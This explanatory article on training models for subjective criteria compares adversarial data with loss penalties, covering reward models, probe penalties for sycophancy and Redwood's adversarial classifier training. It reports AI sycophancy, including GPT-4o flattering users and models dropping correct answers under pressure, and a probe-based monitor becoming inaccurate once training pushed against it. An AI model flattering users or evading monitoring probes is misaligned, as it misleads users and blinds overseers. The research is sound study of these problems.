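# Adversarial training data or a custom loss function: two ways to train a model on subjective criteria

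## What does it mean to train a model on a criterion that cannot be written down?

Developers of machine-learning models often want a quality that people can recognise in a given case but cannot state as an exact formula, such as candour, tact, or reaching an answer for the right reason. These are *subjective criteria*, and judges may disagree about whether a particular answer meets them. Training works on numbers, so developers have to turn the judgement into a number, and they have two main ways to do it. In *adversarial data generation*, they find or write inputs on which the model fails, pair each input with a correct output, and train on the pairs. With a *custom loss function*, they add a *penalty term*, a measurable quantity that grows as the model departs from the criterion, and training reduces it along with the model's ordinary errors.

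*Sycophancy*, for example, means changing an answer to suit the user's stated opinion. A model is sycophantic if it names Canberra as the capital of Australia, then switches to Sydney when the user claims to be fairly sure it is Sydney. Almost anyone can see this fault, but it is much harder to write a formula that detects it in every conversation without also flagging cases where the user is right and the model should change its answer.

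### Losses, gradients and fine-tuning

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, called *parameters*, and training is the search for good values of those numbers. The search uses a *loss* to score each prediction. The loss is zero when the prediction matches the right answer and grows with the size of the error. The textbook section *Linear Regression* gives the example of a model that predicts a house's price from its floor area and age. The loss is half the squared difference between the predicted price and the real one, so an error of 3 gives nine times the loss of an error of 1. Averaging the loss over all the training examples gives a single number for the whole model.

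The *gradient* of that average is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Training moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. For large data sets, each step uses only a small random batch of examples, because a hundred examples give a usable estimate of the gradient over millions.

Language models train in the same way. Each training example is a prompt with a desired reply, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of that reply. The loss is 0.69 for a word with probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one with probability 0.01.

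*Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that has already learned from a large general data set. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes the supervised form, in which people annotate input–output pairs for a task and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on those pairs. Developers also fine-tune by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model produces its own replies, a scoring rule gives each one a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A reward is in effect a loss with the sign reversed, so a developer subtracts a penalty from a reward and adds it to a loss.

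A toy experiment in *Linear Regression* shows how much a model depends on both its data and its loss. Twenty points lie on the line y = 2x, except that the label of the sixth has been corrupted from 12 to 10,000. A line through the origin, fitted by squared error, then has a slope of 22.88 instead of 2.00. One wrong label has changed the slope more than elevenfold, with no change to the loss. Replacing squared error with absolute error, which grows only in proportion to the miss, brings the slope back to 2.00 even with the corrupted label. The textbook uses the example to warn about typing errors, but it also shows that a developer can change a model through either the data or the loss. Adversarial data generation deliberately changes the data, using correct labels.

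### The combined objective

The quantity that training minimises, its *objective*, can hold both levers at once:

J(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) + λ · P(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's output on input xᵢ, yᵢ for the correct output, and ℓ for the loss on that one example. The part before the plus sign is the average task loss over all n examples. P(θ) is the penalty, and the *penalty weight* λ sets how much it counts relative to the task loss.

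A developer who generates adversarial data keeps the form of this expression and changes the list of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). Researchers who study image classifiers often reserve the term *adversarial example* for a picture altered too slightly for a person to notice. For subjective criteria, it is more useful to apply the term to any input that somebody chooses because the model handles it badly, even if the input looks ordinary. For a sycophantic model, an arithmetic question that includes a user's confident wrong answer is an adversarial example, and its label is the right answer.

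A developer who writes a custom loss can leave the pairs alone and add a penalty, λ · P(θ), to the objective. The simplest penalty in common use, half the sum of the squared weights, is not subjective. The textbook section *Weight Decay* illustrates it with a model that predicts room temperature from two thermometers placed side by side. When the thermometers agree, weights of 1 and 1 on the two readings give the same prediction as weights of 501 and −499. But the second pair of weights magnifies any disagreement hundreds of times, and a small training sample can still favour it by chance. With λ at 0.001, the penalty adds 0.001 to the objective for the modest weights and about 250 for the huge ones, which is enough to make training favour the modest weights.

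At each step, training moves the parameters against the gradient of the task loss plus λ times the gradient of the penalty, so the penalty has to change smoothly as the parameters change. When λ is zero, the penalty has no effect. When λ is enormous, the weights in the thermometer model shrink to nothing, which minimizes the penalty but makes the thermometer useless because the model ignores its inputs. The code in *Weight Decay* therefore reports the task loss on fresh data without the penalty, so that runs with different values of λ remain comparable.

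No theory gives the right λ for a quality such as tact. According to artint.info's *Overfitting*, error and penalty usually come in different units, so λ also has to convert between them. Developers choose λ from prior knowledge, from similar problems or by trying values on held-out data. For language models, *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) notes that methods that add reward terms to the ordinary loss at fixed weights implicitly assume that the reward is well specified and not very noisy. A reward for a subjective criterion seldom meets either condition.

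A program can compute the size of the weights exactly, but it can't do the same for a subjective criterion, so P has to be a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the criterion. Some proxies use the model's output, such as the length of a reply or the score that another model gives it. Others use the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that detects a trait from those activations, such as whether the model is giving in to the user in the reply it is writing, and its score can serve as P.

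### Brevity, sycophancy and tact

Some subjective criteria are harder to measure than others. *Learning from feedback*, a textbook chapter by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, uses the comparison of a diner who can tell whether a dish is well cooked without knowing how to cook. The comparison fits some criteria better than others.

A program can measure brevity roughly by counting words, but people want a reply no longer than the question needs. Forty words may be too many to give a date and too few to give a diagnosis. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a scoring system that allows for both kinds of criteria. A language model writes a list of criteria for each prompt and marks each one as a "hard rule" or a "principle", and a judge model with a Python interpreter then gives a verdict on every item. "Under 100 words" would fit as a hard rule because code can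 check it, while "no longer than it needs to be" is closer to a principle.

Sycophancy is easy to recognise but hard to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, a broader form of sycophancy than switching answers. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that users in its small trials seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had reported that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy to check this impression against. It relied on the favourable evaluations and trial results, a decision it later called wrong. The newsletter Interconnects was somewhat sympathetic, saying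 that it is hard to identify what is off about a strange model and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". The testers were right, but we can't tell from one episode how often such impressions are false alarms.

People cannot even recognize tact reliably. If a user asks whether a weak short story is ready to send to publishers, a reply that opens with two paragraphs on its strengths will look considerate to one reader and evasive to another, and neither is wrong. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists tone among the criteria that matter in "non-verifiable" domains, where nobody can check a response against a ground truth. Its training data consist of pairs of responses, each with a single 0 or 1 to mark the preferred one. If readers disagree about a pair, someone has to choose one label before the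 pair can enter such a data set.

### The backflip experiment of 2017

The best-known early demonstration that people can train a model on something they have not defined comes from simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues started from the observation that many goals are hard to specify. To reward a robot for scrambling an egg, a programmer would need a formula that calculates the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula tends to produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what the programmer wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't always help either, because a person cannot easily show a machine with a very different body how to move.

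Their method asked a person only to compare. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, started with random movements. The person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one closer to a backflip; they could also call the pair equal, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers discarded it. From the choices the researchers trained a *reward model*, a model that learns from human judgements to score behaviour and whose scores then train another model. It gives every moment of a clip a number. If the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the former is

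exp(R₁) / ( exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) )

Two clips with equal totals are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives a clip a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The researchers trained the reward model to predict the person's choices as closely as possible. To allow for human error, they assumed that one answer in ten was random. Meanwhile, they used reinforcement learning to train the robot to earn high scores from the reward model. As the robot improved, they collected new clips of it and chose for comparison the pairs on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed most.

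After about 900 comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, Hopper could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same experiment, the robot had by then gone through some 70 hours of simulated practice. For comparison, the OpenAI researchers also wrote a reward function by hand. It took them two hours and it worked, but they found the resulting flip much less elegant. In words, their formula was

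reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

This is thin evidence about the two ways of working in general. It concerns one behaviour, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves and also judged elegance themselves, from a pair of short animations. The hour also leaves out the work of building the learning system. The paper has firmer results on tasks with a known correct reward, where contractors who had never seen the algorithm did most of the comparing. On the simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven, and in Qbert the system trained on human feedback never got past the first level.

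One robotics task allows a nearly direct comparison between human judgements and a formula. The standard reward for a four-legged robot called Ant already included a bonus for staying upright. The researchers told their raters to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright", and training on the raters' choices clearly beat training on comparisons generated from the standard reward. The researchers tentatively explain that the raters' sense of upright guided the robot better than the hand-made bonus did. The human-feedback result comes from a single run, so it is only suggestive.

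*Preference Transformer* (2023) reported a Hopper that did several flips in one jump after 300 comparisons. Its reward model took past moments into account; a version that scored each moment by itself failed because it could not count rotations. Whether a criterion can be written down also depends partly on who or what writes it. *Text2Reward* (2023) printed a backflip reward function that a language model had written without any worked example, including a deduction of 100 points for touching the ground with anything but the foot.

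### Where the judgement enters

The comparisons and the formula both relied on human judgement. People made 900 small decisions about particular clips for the comparisons, and nobody had to say what a backflip is. The formula required a few decisions that applied to every clip: reward height, reward backward motion, and give height six times the coefficient of the slide. Somebody picked the number 0.3, presumably because the robot moved better with it, since no definition of a backflip yields that number.

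One practical advantage of judging cases is that people do it more consistently. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. A coefficient is even harder than a score for a person to inspect and approve, and it interacts with the other coefficients. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a weighted set of reward signals, and the April 2025 update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

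The backflip reward model also combines the two approaches. It replaced the hand-written formula but was learned entirely from labelled cases. A penalty can be learned from labels in the same way, so the approaches form a range. At one end, a developer trains the model directly on corrected examples, and at the other, the developer writes a formula such as a word count and adds it to the loss. Learned scorers fall in between. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) outlines how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Developers first fine-tuned it on examples, then trained a reward model on human comparisons, then used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. More recent systems often have a language model score each reply against a written rubric, which *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes as converting a fuzzy preference into a single number.

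Suppose a developer has two hundred replies that people have marked as sycophantic. The developer can have someone write the replies the model should have given, and fine-tune on those. Or the developer can add some sound replies for contrast, fit a probe to tell the two kinds apart, and penalise the probe's score during training. Both methods start from the same human judgements, but the second applies them through the probe, so any mistakes in the probe also affect what the model learns.

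## How is a subjective criterion turned into a penalty in the loss?

To penalise sycophancy, a developer has to choose a proxy for it, make that proxy computable during training, set the penalty weight λ, and then check the trained model with a measure not used in training. The choice of proxy matters most, because training will reduce whatever the proxy measures. The three main kinds of proxy are a hand-written formula, a measure of which inputs the model relies on, and a probe fitted to labelled examples.

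### A formula for length

Length is the easiest proxy to write down. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes a penalty that Arora and Zanette proposed in 2025 for models that reason at length before they answer. The developer samples several replies to the same question and works out the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct ones. A wrong reply earns nothing. A correct reply earns

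reward = 1 − α · s( (length − mean) / standard deviation )

where s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α is a penalty weight that does the same job as λ. With α at 0.5, a correct reply of average length earns 0.75. One that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.56, and one that is two standard deviations shorter earns 0.94.

The formula compares each reply only with other replies to the same question, so a hard problem can still have a long answer. This matches the criterion "no longer than it needs to be" more closely than a word limit would, although nobody has specified how long each answer needs to be. The standard is the average length of the model's own correct replies, so it will be too long if all of those replies are padded.

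The exact formula may not matter much. *DLER* (2025) uses a blunt one that gives no reward to any reply over a target length. It also tested several more elaborate length penalties in the same training recipe. Each gave a different balance between accuracy and brevity, and none improved on both at once.

### Penalising reliance on the wrong inputs

A penalty on the output can't detect whether a model reached a right answer for a bad reason. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a master's thesis, retells a story about a father who stands on a motorway bridge and points out the sports cars to his son. The boy says he has understood, then calls an old red Beetle a sports car, because he thinks all sports cars are red. The father labelled every car correctly, but his examples fitted the boy's rule as well as the right one.

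Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a penalty for this problem. One of their motivating cases was a model that had learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk for patients with pneumonia. Asthma actually raises it, but the hospitals had given those patients better care. The method asks people to mark, for each training example, the inputs that should not affect the answer. The marks form a table A, with Aₙⱼ = 1 if input j should be irrelevant for example n and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

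L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σₘ θₘ²

The sum before λ₁ is the ordinary classification loss, where ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The sum after λ₂ is the penalty on large weights from the thermometer example. The middle term is new. For each marked input, the derivative measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if that input changed slightly. The formula squares these derivatives and adds them up, so the loss rises when the model reacts to an input that a person has marked as irrelevant. Where nobody has marked anything, this penalty is zero.

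The researchers chose not to reward high sensitivity to the relevant inputs, because a model that is already sure of its answer should barely react to a small change in any input, and because nobody knows in advance how large the sensitivity should be. So if a doctor marks the asthma column, the penalty can stop the model from using it but can't teach the model that asthma is dangerous. On toy images that either of two rules could classify, penalising the pixels behind one rule made the network learn the other.

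Sycophancy doesn't fit this scheme easily, because no single input contains the user's opinion. It may be one word or a whole paragraph, and the same words may also contain the question. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, moved the penalty from the inputs to the activations. They average the activations for examples that show a trait, subtract the average for examples that don't, and treat the difference as the trait's direction inside the network. The penalty then measures how much the model's decision depends on that direction. A model that screens résumés may register an applicant's gender, for instance, as long as its score would stay the same if the gender changed. The version they found best for sycophancy was

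P = average of ( sensitivity of the decision to the direction × amount of the direction present )²

### A probe for sycophancy

The third kind of proxy is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation in one layer of the network by a weight and adds up the results. Nobody has to write a formula for the trait or mark any inputs, but the developer fits the weights to examples that people have labelled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cautions that a probe's high accuracy shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it.

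Papadatos and Freedman (2024) ran an early test of a probe as a penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They studied *feedback sycophancy*, in which a model praises a piece of writing more when the user says they like it. Their probe read a reward model's activations as it scored a reply, so the evidence against replies the reward model favoured came from its own activations.

They fitted the probe to 398 examples from four sources:

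| Source | Examples | What counted as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Survey questions about language research | 100 | Agreeing with the user's opinion |
| Film reviews that the user calls positive or negative | 100 | Agreeing when the user is wrong |
| Open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 to please someone | 106 | Giving in, in replies that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked |
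| Feedback on poems that the user likes or dislikes | 92 | Matching the user's view instead of giving neutral feedback |

The researchers included film reviews because a probe trained only on the survey questions classified all agreement as sycophantic, including agreement that the earth is round. They also removed reviews that a small language model got wrong when no user had given an opinion, since a model that repeats a user's mistake might have made the same mistake without the user's opinion.

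The researchers fitted a separate probe to each layer, holding back a fifth of the examples for testing, and chose layer 16, where the probe classified 94% of the test examples correctly. That is only about 80 examples. More reassuringly, the probe also gave higher scores to sycophantic answers on a set of political questions that it had never seen. They then combined the probe's score S with the original reward R:

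new reward = R − λ · S

S is positive for replies that look sycophantic, so the formula penalises them, and negative for replies that don't, so they get a bonus.

The researchers applied the new reward through *best-of-N sampling* instead of training a language model on it. OpenChat-3.5 wrote N replies to each prompt, and they kept the one with the highest reward. A larger N means stronger selection, and they went up to N = 32. To measure sycophancy, they asked for feedback on each poem three times, with no opinion from the user, with "I really like the poem", and with "I really dislike the poem". GPT-4 then judged which feedback was more positive. The *positivity gap* is how often the feedback became more positive when the user liked the poem, minus how often it did when the user disliked it. The gap is near zero for a model that ignores the user's opinion and 100 points for a completely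 sycophantic one. Starling-LM, an open model that they measured first on 200 poems, had rates of 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points.

The main experiment used 300 poems and a reward model called UltraRM. As N increased, the gap grew when the researchers selected replies by the original reward and shrank when they used the new reward. With a smaller reward model, Starling-RM, the original reward already reduced sycophancy, contrary to what the researchers expected from earlier work, and the penalty only reduced it faster.

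These results show that the penalised reward ranks less sycophantic replies higher, but not what happens when a model trains on that reward for thousands of steps. They also don't measure the quality of the feedback. A model that returned the same bland paragraph for every poem would have a positivity gap of about zero. The researchers left the trade-off with performance to future work.

### Later results

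Probes have since become a common source of reward, partly because they are cheap. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the 3,766 labels behind one reward probe cost about $2.43. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to train a 12-billion-parameter model to correct its own factual errors. Each reward cost about a ninetieth as much as a judgement from the large model with web search that had supplied the labels. Hallucinations fell by 58%, but that figure includes the effect of a second set of probes that flagged doubtful claims while the model was in use. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer errors to begin with.

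Sycophancy has been harder to reduce. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported two sets of experiments on it in 2026. Both involved *direct preference optimisation*, which fine-tunes a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model.

Like Papadatos and Freedman, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) subtracted λ times a concept score from the reward in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, but they also trained a model on the result. The model was already quite sycophantic before this stage of training, and raising λ brought sycophancy back only to about that level. Very large values reduced accuracy on general benchmarks without reducing sycophancy further. The same kind of penalty was much better at curbing excessive formatting and restoring refusals of harmful requests. However, linear probes were imprecise even on formatting. A probe for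 one feature, such as bold text, tended to respond to decorated text in general, so an intervention against one habit changed others.

Fel and colleagues then compared a penalty on each answer with the reliance penalty described above. They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned its answer to a factual question after the user said the answer was wrong. Penalising each answer worked no better than training more gently, because it reduced sycophancy only to the extent that the model also lost the benefits of the training. The reliance penalty kept sycophancy at its earlier level and preserved nearly all the benefits, in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Other versions of the reliance penalty failed in the same experiment, so the success was specific to one formula.

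The earlier approach may have had so little effect here because of the training data. A language model judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the preference pairs, and more often in the rejected replies. The preferred replies mostly came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. The researchers suspect that the trained model picked up this overall difference, although hardly any single reply displayed it. If so, a penalty on single replies would have little effect. Papadatos and Freedman had an easier problem because UltraRM visibly favoured flattering replies, so they could use the probe to lower each reply's score. A developer can look for this problem in advance by checking how much the proxy varies across the training data.

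### Getting a gradient from generated text

A penalty has to change smoothly with the parameters. The ordinary loss does, because the desired reply is fixed and only its probability changes. The penalty Ross and colleagues use is also smooth. It contains a derivative with respect to the inputs, which standard software can differentiate again with respect to the parameters.

A score on text that the model itself writes, by contrast, gives no useful slope to send back through the text to the parameters. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and the program picks one. A tiny change to a parameter shifts the probabilities slightly, but the program usually still picks the same word, so the score doesn't change. Occasionally it picks a different word, and the score jumps.

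But the *average* score over all the replies that the model might give is smooth, because it depends on the probabilities. If π(y | x) is the probability of reply y to prompt x, the average score is the sum of π(y | x) · S(y) over all replies. Its gradient is the sum of S(y) · ∇π(y | x), and since the gradient of a logarithm is ∇log π = ∇π / π, this can be rewritten as

∇ E[ S(y) ] = E[ S(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

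where E stands for the average over replies drawn from the model. This is the *policy-gradient identity*. It needs only the score of each reply and the gradient of that reply's log-probability, which the model can supply. The score itself can come from anywhere, including a person, a word count or a commercial model that reveals nothing about its workings. The developer samples some replies, multiplies each score by the gradient of that reply's log-probability, and averages the results.

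The drawback is noise, which appears even in a small invented example. A user who loves their own weak poem asks for an opinion, and the model can give a flattering reply, which gets a reward of 2.0, or a candid one, which gets 1.6. A single parameter controls the choice, and each reply currently has a probability of 0.5. A small increase in the parameter raises the log-probability of the flattering reply at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the candid reply at the same rate. The true gradient of the average reward is 0.1, slightly in favour of flattery. But a sample of the flattering reply gives an estimate of 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0, and a sample of the candid reply gives 1.6 × (−0.5) = −0.8. The average of the two estimates is correct, but each is far off, and one has the wrong sign. It would take about 80 samples to reduce the typical error to the size of the gradient itself.

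Subtracting a baseline from the reward greatly reduces the noise in these estimates. If the developer subtracts the average reward, 1.8, the estimates become 0.2 × 0.5 and −0.2 × −0.5, which both equal 0.1. This doesn't bias the result, because every reply's reward changes by the same amount. In practice nobody knows the true average, so *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* samples several replies to each prompt and compares each reply's reward with the mean of the others. Every extra sample requires generating and scoring another full reply. Much of the noise still remains, because real replies contain hundreds of words and a single score doesn't show which of them affected it.

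A penalty on the trained model's own activations avoids most of this. Activations change smoothly with the parameters, so training can send the gradient of a probe's score back through the network, even on a fixed piece of text. Activation consistency training works this way, penalising the difference between the activations on two versions of a prompt. But the developer needs the model's weights and activations, so anyone who can reach the model only through a company's interface can't use this method.

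How a probe's penalty can train a language model depends on whose activations the probe reads. Papadatos and Freedman's probe read the reward model, which takes only the finished text as input, so a developer who wanted to train a language model on their penalty would still need the policy gradient. The same was true for Prasad and colleagues, whose probes read a frozen copy of the original model. For a probe that reads the model being trained, Fel and colleagues write the gradient of the penalty as the sum of two parts. The first is the policy gradient, which changes how likely the model is to produce each reply. The second changes the activations, and therefore the score, for the same reply. A developer can remove the second part by treating the score as a constant when computing the gradient.

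### Setting λ

Suppose a probe gives the flattering reply about the poem a sycophancy score of +0.5 and the candid one −0.3. The penalised rewards are then 2.0 − 0.5λ and 1.6 + 0.3λ. Both equal 1.75 at λ = 0.5, and the candid reply has the higher reward for any larger λ.

A second user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and asks whether that's right. The model should agree. But probes are imperfect, and this one gives the agreeing reply a score of +0.2 because it sounds like other agreeable replies. A reply that disputes the claim gets a score of −0.4 and a much lower reward.

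| Reply | Reward | Sycophancy score | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the poem | 2.0 | +0.5 | 1.875 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Candid about the poem | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.675 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Agrees about Canberra | 2.2 | +0.2 | 2.15 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Disputes Canberra | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

The model learns to flatter when λ is 0.25, gets both cases right when it is 1, and learns to contradict a correct user when it is 3. That last error begins once λ exceeds 2. In general, a penalty reverses the model's preference once λ exceeds the difference in reward divided by the difference in score, so the threshold varies from case to case. If a subtler piece of flattery also led by 0.4 in reward but differed by only 0.1 in score, λ would have to exceed 4 to correct it, and the model would then contradict the user who is right about Canberra. No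 value of λ handles all three cases, so the developer would need a better probe.

Length penalties have run into the same trouble in practice. Some reinforcement-learning methods compare each reply with the average for its group, so a correct reply can end up below average just because it is long, and training then makes it less likely. *SmartThinker* (2026) works out the largest λ that prevents this:

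λ ≤ share of wrong replies / (mean length reward − lowest length reward)

The limit on λ is about 0.36 if a quarter of the replies are wrong, the mean length reward is −0.3 and the lowest is −1. If every reply is correct, the limit is zero, and any penalty will count against the longest correct answer. *SmartThinker* therefore recalculates λ during training instead of fixing it at the start.

Because λ also converts between units, workable values range widely. Ross and colleagues mostly used a λ₁ of 1,000 because that made the penalty about as large as the classification loss. In the Goodfire experiments on sycophancy, good values for the reliance penalty were between 0.1 and 1. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports a case where accuracy dominated training despite having a lower weight than length, because the accuracy reward had a much larger scale.

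Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that the penalty varied 0.75 times as much as the reward. To do this, they generated 32 replies for each poem in a set and measured how much the rewards and the probe scores varied. If rewards typically varied by 0.8 and probe scores by 3, for example, λ would be 0.75 × 0.8 / 3 = 0.2. This gives a sensible starting point, but someone still has to choose the 0.75.

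*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared several penalty strengths. A strength of 1.0 made replies much shorter but left little improvement in performance. Lowering the strength made replies longer and improved performance up to a point, after which further reductions only made replies longer. The researchers chose 0.33, near that point.

### Checking with a different measure

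A falling penalty shows that training has reduced the proxy, but the developer needs separate evidence about the criterion itself. Papadatos and Freedman selected replies with a probe but evaluated them using GPT-4's comparisons of their tone. In a trial on 20 poems, GPT-4's judgement changed 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two comments, so they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) also trains with a linear probe and reports a second metric to check that its gains are not artefacts of the probe.

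Training a model against a probe can make that probe inaccurate. Fel and colleagues trained a model on number puzzles with a penalty based on a probe that detected attempts to open a forbidden file. When the gradient passed through the probe's score, the probe's accuracy on a fixed set of recorded attempts fell from 0.98 to 0.57, close to guessing. A new probe fitted to the trained model still reached 0.97 or better, so the model still contained the information that the original probe could no longer detect reliably.

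The check should also cover what the penalty might have damaged. For sycophancy, that means a general benchmark and prompts in which the user is right, since a model that disputes everything would pass a test containing only users' mistakes.

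## How are adversarial examples generated, labelled and trained on?

With adversarial data, a developer doesn't have to build a proxy for sycophancy, but does need a supply of prompts on which the model is sycophantic and a right answer for each one. Getting them usually takes several rounds of the same loop:

1. Describe the criterion in words, with rulings on hard cases, so that different people judge the same reply alike.
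2. Search for inputs on which the current model fails.
3. Judge each candidate to confirm that the model really did fail.
4. Attach the correct output. For a classifier this is a label. For a language model it is a good reply, or a pair of replies with the better one marked.
5. Mix these examples with ordinary training data.
6. Retrain the model.
7. Search again, this time against the retrained model.

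Suppose a tester finds that a model changes its answer for Australia's capital from Canberra to Sydney when the user mentions having lived in Australia for years. The tester asks the question again without the remark, and the model answers correctly, so the remark caused the error. The developer writes a reply that politely repeats the correct answer and trains the model on it together with ordinary conversations, including some in which the user rightly corrects the model. Without those corrections, the model could reduce its loss by never changing its answer. If the retraining works, the remark no longer changes the answer, and the tester has to look for another way to cause an error.

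### Why developers search for failures

A developer could instead collect random prompts and label the model's answers, but this is slow when failures are rare. If a model fails once in 10,000 prompts, 20,000 random prompts will contain about two failures, while a searcher who succeeds once in 50 tries will find about 400 in the same number of tries. Even if each try took ten times as long as checking a random prompt, the searcher would find 20 times as many failures per hour.

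The number of failures matters because training minimises the average loss. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on ordinary prompts, a loss of about 0.05 each, and a probability of 0.01 on the failures, a loss of about 4.6 each. Two failures among 20,000 prompts make up less than 1% of the total loss, so training does little to correct them. If the developer adds 400 failures to 20,000 ordinary prompts, the failures make up almost two-thirds of the total loss.

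However, the 400 failures are a biased sample, because they are the ones this searcher knew how to find. They may have little in common with the two that ordinary users would have run into, so retraining can fix all 400 without fixing either of those two.

### People with and without software tools

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried the whole process on a deliberately simple criterion in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, which was never supposed to introduce an injury. The researchers trained a classifier to estimate the probability that a sentence did so, and discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. A failure was a sentence that introduced an injury but was not discarded.

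The researchers used a written rule to decide which sentences described an injury. A sentence counted if, on the most natural reading, it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have thought. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and to have begun by the end of the sentence. Illness and death also counted as injuries. A separate document covered edge cases. Labellers answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure", and the researchers treated "Unsure" as "Yes" in training because they wanted a cautious classifier.

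The first classifier learned from 166,210 labelled snippets, about a tenth of them injurious. The researchers then attacked it in three ways and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and checked the classifier's score as they went. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%. This gave 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those snippets, and the researchers kept only the paraphrases that the classifier let through. This gave 12,514 more.
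- Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This gave another 4,904.

For a fair comparison, the researchers removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so every classifier trained on the same number of examples. They then timed contractors as they looked for new failures:

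| Average time to find one failure | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Classifier after all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time a search took, with or without the tool. Snippets that got past the final classifier also got past the earlier ones nearly as often, which suggests that retraining left some old weaknesses in place and created few new ones.

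Random sampling can be an inefficient way to find failures. To measure performance on ordinary stories, the project's researchers had people label 100,033 random snippets at least twice each. The original classifier missed two of the 2,447 injurious ones. At ten seconds a label, finding those two failures would take more than 550 hours of work, while a contractor could find one by hand in 20 minutes.

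On these ordinary stories, however, adversarial training made no visible difference. The final classifier also missed two injurious snippets, and the intermediate classifiers missed two or three. All of them were already very reliable because the researchers had set the threshold below 0.25 per cent, which also made the filter reject about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little harm, since the language model could write another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones.

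The researchers briefly tried custom loss functions in the same project. Their standard loss, the same logarithmic one that language models use, falls by 0.69 when the score of an injurious snippet rises from 1% to 2%, and by the same amount when it rises from 50% to 100%. With a threshold of 2%, only the first change could affect whether the snippet is rejected. They wrote several losses that better reflected what they wanted, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the others. Including the adversarial examples three to five times as often also had almost no effect. They didn't collect rigorous data on either idea. The custom losses also only changed how much each error counted and didn't measure anything new about the text, so we can't conclude much about penalties in general from this result.

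### Redwood's correction

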